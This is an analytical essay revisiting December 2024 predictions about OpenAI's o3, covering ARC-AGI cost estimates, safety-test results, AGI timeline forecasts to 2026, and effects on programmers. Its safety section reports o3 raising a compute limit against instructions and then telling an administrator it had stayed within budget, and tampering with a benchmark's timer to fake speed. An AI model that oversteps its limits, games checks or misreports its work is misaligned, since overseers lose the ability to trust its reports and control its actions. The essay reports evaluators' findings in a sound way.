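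The tenfold jump in March came only from a change in the assumed price, since the token count was the same. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, another TechCrunch reprint, quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that o1-pro was a closer comparison because of the amount of test-time compute. The jump attracted attention as a sign that o3 was far more expensive than people had thought.

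The o1-pro price was probably a poor choice. Lambert cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1-pro answers by running several attempts in parallel and picking the most common result. If so, its high price per token presumably covers attempts that the customer never sees. ARC Prize's 5.7 billion tokens already include all 1,024 attempts per puzzle, so applying the o1-pro price to them would count the cost of repeated attempts twice. The same could be true of the o3-pro price to a lesser degree. However, Lambert suspected that o3-preview was built on a larger base model than o1, which would make each token more expensive to produce. A few thousand dollars per puzzle is more believable than $34,000, but these figures are based on list prices, and OpenAI's own costs could be well below them.

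The current table on ARC Prize's page also seems to contain an error. It lists the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles at $66,772, or $167 per puzzle, although the same configuration cost $26 per puzzle on the semi-private set. The run used 111 million tokens, so $66,772 corresponds to the old o1-pro price. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle.

The assumed price also affects o3-preview's claim to first place. The rules that Lambert quotes allowed $10,000 for all 500 puzzles, public and semi-private together. Running the cheaper configuration on all 500 would have cost about $8,700 at the o1 price, which is within that limit, but $11,600 at the o3-pro price and $87,000 at the o1-pro price. ARC Prize's page still says that the 75.7% run was within budget, which is true at the o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens if only the 100 semi-private puzzles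 are counted.

Compared with people, o3-preview was expensive on any of these assumptions. ARC Prize says it paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, which may be a little low for a fair comparison. In the later ARC-AGI-2 sessions, participants got $115 to $150 for 90 minutes plus $5 for each puzzle solved, or something like $12 to $14 per solved puzzle, though those puzzles were harder. Even at that rate, the cheap configuration cost about twice as much as a person, and the expensive one hundreds of times as much. At the o3-pro price, the extra computing cost about $453,000 and solved about 12 more puzzles, or some $38,000 for each. Mowshowitz was right to make cost his main reservation about the 87.5% score, but it is a much weaker objection to the 75.7% score.

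### What the safety tests found

The system card reports what OpenAI and several outside organisations found in the safety testing promised in December. Its results cover the released o3 and earlier versions of it, and don't show how safe o3-preview was.

OpenAI concluded that o3 was below its "High" risk threshold in the three areas it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It was least comfortable about biology, where several tests suggested that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It added a second model to block dangerous conversations. In a simulation, this monitor caught all but 4 of 309 unsafe conversations testers had produced. The simulation did not include the determined users Mowshowitz had worried about, who change their approach after being blocked.

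The released o3's programming results don't support Mowshowitz's suggestion that o3 might have reached the level of AGI in coding. The model could repair well-specified faults and answered coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews almost perfectly, but it reproduced only 44% of a sample of code changes that OpenAI's own engineers had made. When asked to replicate recent AI research papers from scratch, it scored 18%, below o1's 23%. OpenAI itself said the models performed poorly on realistic or open-ended tasks. An AGI-level programmer would do well on such tasks, so on this evidence the commenter who had objected to Mowshowitz's generous reading was right, at least about the model that customers got.

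o3 also made things up more often than its predecessor. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, it gave false answers 33% of the time, against 16% for o1, although it also gave more correct ones (59% against 47%). OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall. If the percentages are shares of all questions, o3 answered 92 in every 100 and o1 only 63. Of the 29 additional answers, 12 were right and 17 were wrong, so a user would have been better off if o3 had declined to give them. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the cause.

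Pattern Labs, an outside security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and concluded that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found less scheming than in o1 but some plain dishonesty. In one test, o3 had a budget of 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator asked about this, it replied that it had stayed within the original budget. Apollo thought o3 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way but might well mislead users about its mistakes.

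METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had access to earlier versions of the model for 15 days. It estimated that o3 could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, succeeding half of the time, which was more than METR had projected from earlier trends. It also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of attempts. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR gave such attempts a score of zero.

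METR did not think o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe, but it warned that tests of a finished model can give only limited assurance, and it recommended testing during development as well. In December, Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz had also asked for testing during development. OpenAI says in the system card that it ran its own automated evaluations throughout the training of the released o3.

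## From 2025 to December 2026: what became of the forecasts

"o3, Oh My" gives no date for AGI, so Mowshowitz left no timeline to check. (A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as matching human experts at nearly all tasks.) Other forecasters recorded dates around the time of the announcement, and o3 seems to have changed the best-documented of these forecasts very little.

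### Dates before and after the announcement

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its later post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the past medians of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, meaning the dates by which each thought AGI had an even chance of having arrived.

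Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since late 2022, when he joined OpenAI, and was still 2027 in January 2025, so the announcement did not change it. Lifland's went from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 in December. He attributes the change to early results from a forecasting model and to surprisingly good scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks, and does not mention o3.

Nikola Jurkovic, who worked with Lifland on the forecasting argument behind that model, published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* shortly after the livestream. Jurkovic's median forecast was 2027, and o3 had not changed it much because the date was already so early.

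People without such early dates may have changed their forecasts more. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that short timelines "swept the AI world" after o1 and o3. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), he cites Sam Altman's January 2025 statement that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis's estimate of three to five years. He also thinks the hype slightly overstated what people really believed.

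The o3 announcement's clearest measured effect was on forecasts of test scores. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so some answered before the announcement and some after. The later answers were generally more bullish. On FrontierMath, o3's announced score was already above the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025.

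### Three months from o1 to o3

OpenAI's staff expected more jumps like this one. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown pointed out that the company had announced o1 only three months before o3, and he saw every reason for the trend to continue. His colleague Jason Wei compared this pace with that of pretraining, the older method of training ever larger models to predict text, which had produced a new model every one or two years.

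The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known online as Davidad, replied that the two announcements came at different stages of development. OpenAI had delayed announcing o1 for safety testing but announced o3 before its safety testing began. Mowshowitz therefore put the true gap between the models at four to five months, which he still found scary.

He also expected the next jump of this size to take substantially longer. Part of o3's gain came from spending more than $1,000 on a task, and few tasks justify spending $10,000 on a slow answer that may be wrong. The method was also new, so OpenAI had probably found the easiest improvements first. But he allowed that o3 might speed up AI research enough to make up for this.

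Customers waited longer than either side's figure. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and o3 seven months later, on 16 April 2025, and the released o3 was weaker than the one in the charts. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford calls the rollout slow and underwhelming compared with December's expectations.

Later measurements partly support each side. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete half of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), this length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but in 2025 it was doubling about every 135 days. The data would also fit a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by progress close to the historical rate, roughly as Mowshowitz had expected.

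A year later that reading looked weaker. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the doubling time had been about four months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines 40 tests, had also been rising two to three times as fast since the first reasoning models appeared, though other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration. Wei was right that reasoning models would bring faster progress, but neither measure shows that jumps as large as the one from o1 to o3-preview came every three months.

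### Longer timelines in 2025

By the start of 2026, all the forecasters in the table had pushed back their dates. They define AGI differently, so the dates are comparable only within a row.

| Forecaster | Median around the o3 announcement | Median at the start of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3½ years later |
| Lifland | 2032 | January 2035 | about 2½ years later |
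| Jurkovic | end of 2027 | end of 2029 | 2 years later |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | July 2031 | November 2033 | 2 years and 4 months later |

Lifland was back at about the date he had given before o3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lowered his estimate of the chance that AI could do all AI research and development by the start of 2029, from 25% at the start of 2025 to about 15% after GPT-5 came out in August.

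Wiblin gives two main technical reasons for the change of mood. First, training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, had not made models nearly as good at messier work. Second, much of the gain from reasoning models had come from giving them more time to think. Increasing that time from almost nothing to a minute was feasible, but there weren't enough chips to keep multiplying it. This second reason is close to Mowshowitz's first reason for expecting a slower successor to o3.

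The first problem also bears on Mowshowitz's lighter prediction in "o3, Oh My" that o3, with tools and a lot of engineering around it, would be great at planning a wedding, though not necessarily the one the couple wanted. Wiblin lists organising an event that works among the things reasoning models could not do in 2025. Ordinary chatbots did not have the engineering Mowshowitz had in mind, so this isn't a clean test of his prediction, but he seems to have underestimated how much of the difficulty lay outside reasoning.

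Jurkovic's specific forecasts were also too optimistic. Jurkovic predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach around 85% by June 2025, but it was 80.9% at the end of the year. In a note added to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* in February 2026, Jurkovic wrote that the scores had also affected the real world less than expected. That month, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

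### Shorter timelines in 2026

By then opinion was already turning again. Wiblin traces the change to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that many programmers began to trust with substantial projects in December 2025. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

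The big change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

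Lifland and colleagues name a METR report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% in even their most aggressive model.

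Several simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. These results are less independent than they look, because many rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. Lifland and colleagues warn that staff may overstate their own productivity. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

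Jurkovic also returned to a median of about the end of 2027, citing the METR report as the main reason. Jurkovic had given the same date just after the o3 announcement, but the new evidence is about research at another company almost two years later. o3 contributed at most indirectly, as an early model of the kind that now speeds up research. If METR is right, the exception in Mowshowitz's argument has come true with later models.

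Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new forecasts a week later in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews had helped to spread doubts in 2025, now expects superintelligence by 2030. One section covers the many people who remain sceptical.

### The price of an o3-level score

Mowshowitz predicted that answers as good as o3's would not stay expensive, and that people would then pay even more for answers from o4 or o5. The first prediction soon came true on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 1/390 of the $4,560 that ARC Prize estimates for o3-preview's 87.5% run.

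The ratio compares the cost of getting roughly the same score on the same kind of puzzle. It does not mean that computing became 390 times cheaper, or that the cost of other work fell as much. It also depends on which ARC Prize cost estimate is used as the starting point. The ratio would be about 290 with the original estimate of $3,420, and about 2,900 with the highest, $34,200.

The choice of o3-preview run matters even more. One run had scored 75.7% for about $27 per puzzle at the same assumed price. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher for a bit less than half that cost, which is a solid improvement but far smaller than a factor of 390. Most of the 390-fold fall reflects how inefficiently o3-preview gained its last 12 points, by making 1,024 attempts at every puzzle. At $11.64 per puzzle, GPT-5.2 Pro also still cost more than twice the roughly $5 that ARC Prize says it paid people.

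ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots each system's score against its cost per task. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with unfamiliar interactive environments that an AI agent has to adapt to as it goes.

Costs on longer, more practical work have followed a different pattern. In January 2026 Wiblin worried that models were completing longer tasks only through so much extra thinking that they would soon cost more than people. Wiblin had largely withdrawn this by July, after Redwood Research found that the AI's cost on METR's software tasks had stayed at around 3% of a human's as the tasks got longer. Models now write chains of thought hundreds or thousands of times longer than they did several years ago, mainly because people give them bigger jobs. This fits the second half of Mowshowitz's forecast, that buyers would use cheaper intelligence to attempt more.

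### The mathematics forecasts

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had forecast a FrontierMath score of 25% by the end of 2025, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 14% and 60%. When OpenAI announced 25.2% in December 2024, he said the result was about a year early. OpenAI's publicly available models still scored below 20% in Epoch AI's tests in April 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best score at the end of the year as 40.7%, which was above Besiroglu's median but well inside his range.

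The 421 survey respondents did better still, with a median forecast of 40%. The o3 announcement had helped them, since those who answered before it had a median below 24%. David Matolcsi was right that the December score revealed little about mathematical ability, but it was a useful guide to the next year's scores, even though the o3 released to customers scored only about 10%.

The survey was less accurate on other questions. Respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model got 80.9%. (Binksmith and colleagues had excluded o3-preview's 71.7% on this test because, they wrote, it was the best of five attempts.) Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, yet the group underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4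 billion.

Terence Tao's forecast was clearly wrong. In November 2024 he said the problems would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1–3 in June 2026, 19 months later. The forecast was wrong even for the research-level problems Tao had been looking at, Tier 3, which made up about 25% of the set in December 2024. If that share is unchanged, the model must have solved nearly half of Tier 3 even if all its failures were in that tier. If the share has grown, it must have solved more.

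Fable 5 also solved 88% of Tier 4, which Epoch AI had announced the day after the o3 livestream. Elliot Glazer wanted problems so hard that solving them would show abilities on a par with an entire top mathematics department, and he thought Tier 4 might be the last tier Epoch AI would need. Teams of one to three mathematicians were to spend six weeks on each problem. The high scores are hard to explain by access to the answers, since OpenAI had most of the solutions and Anthropic did not.

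These scores come from the version of the test that Epoch AI corrected after its audit. The corrections raised every model's score but left the ranking much the same. The rise from 25 to 87 since 2024 therefore overstates the models' progress, because part of it comes from the changes to the test.

If anything, the audit also makes o3-preview's score look better. Suppose that no answer to a faulty problem could be marked correct, and that the 180 problems OpenAI used had the same share of faulty ones as the full set, 42%. A score of 25.2% would then mean that o3-preview solved about 43% of the sound problems. This is an upper limit, because some of the errors may not have affected the marking. The same correction would raise the earlier models' 2% to about 3.4%, so the ratio between the scores would not change.

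By then AI was also producing new mathematics. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. Wiblin notes that it was a general language model working without mathematical software. Matolcsi had objected that FrontierMath problems require only final answers, but this result needed a proof.

### What happened to programmers

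The most dramatic forecast in "o3, Oh My" comes from a post by a user called Null Pointered, which had 6.4 million views. It told software engineers three years into their careers to quit at once because the field "won't exist in 1.5 years". When someone replied that such talk would make engineers valuable in a year and a half, the poster answered that this was the hope, so the forecast may not have been entirely serious. The economist Robin Hanson said he would bet against it.

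The deadline was June 2026, and Hanson would have won. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were still trying to forecast when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. If that company had not reached that point, the profession as a whole had certainly not disappeared. Hanson's other claim, that working in software should make people worry less about AI, is about job security and is harder to settle.

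METR's results help explain why engineers were still needed. By mid-2026 the best models could often complete software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. But according to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More attempts help with the middle group, but a person still has to do the tasks the model never completes. METR's tasks are also clearly specified, and the people it compares the models with are new to the code, so an engineer who knew the code well might finish much faster.

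Mowshowitz predicted more cautiously that programming would change rather than vanish. He thought engineers would tell the AI what to code, and that anyone still writing code line by line in two years would be "a dinosaur". One reader objected that current models had almost never solved a real problem at work and were about as helpful as chatting with an empty text file. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy was still dismissing AI agents as "slop". Two months later he wrote that programmers were writing less and less of the code themselves and that he had never felt so far behind.

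By the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code. Mowshowitz had predicted how people would work, and at the AI companies, at least, writing code by hand had become the exception within the two years he gave. Anthropic isn't a typical employer, since it makes a coding model and gives its staff every reason to use it, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how many programmers have jobs.
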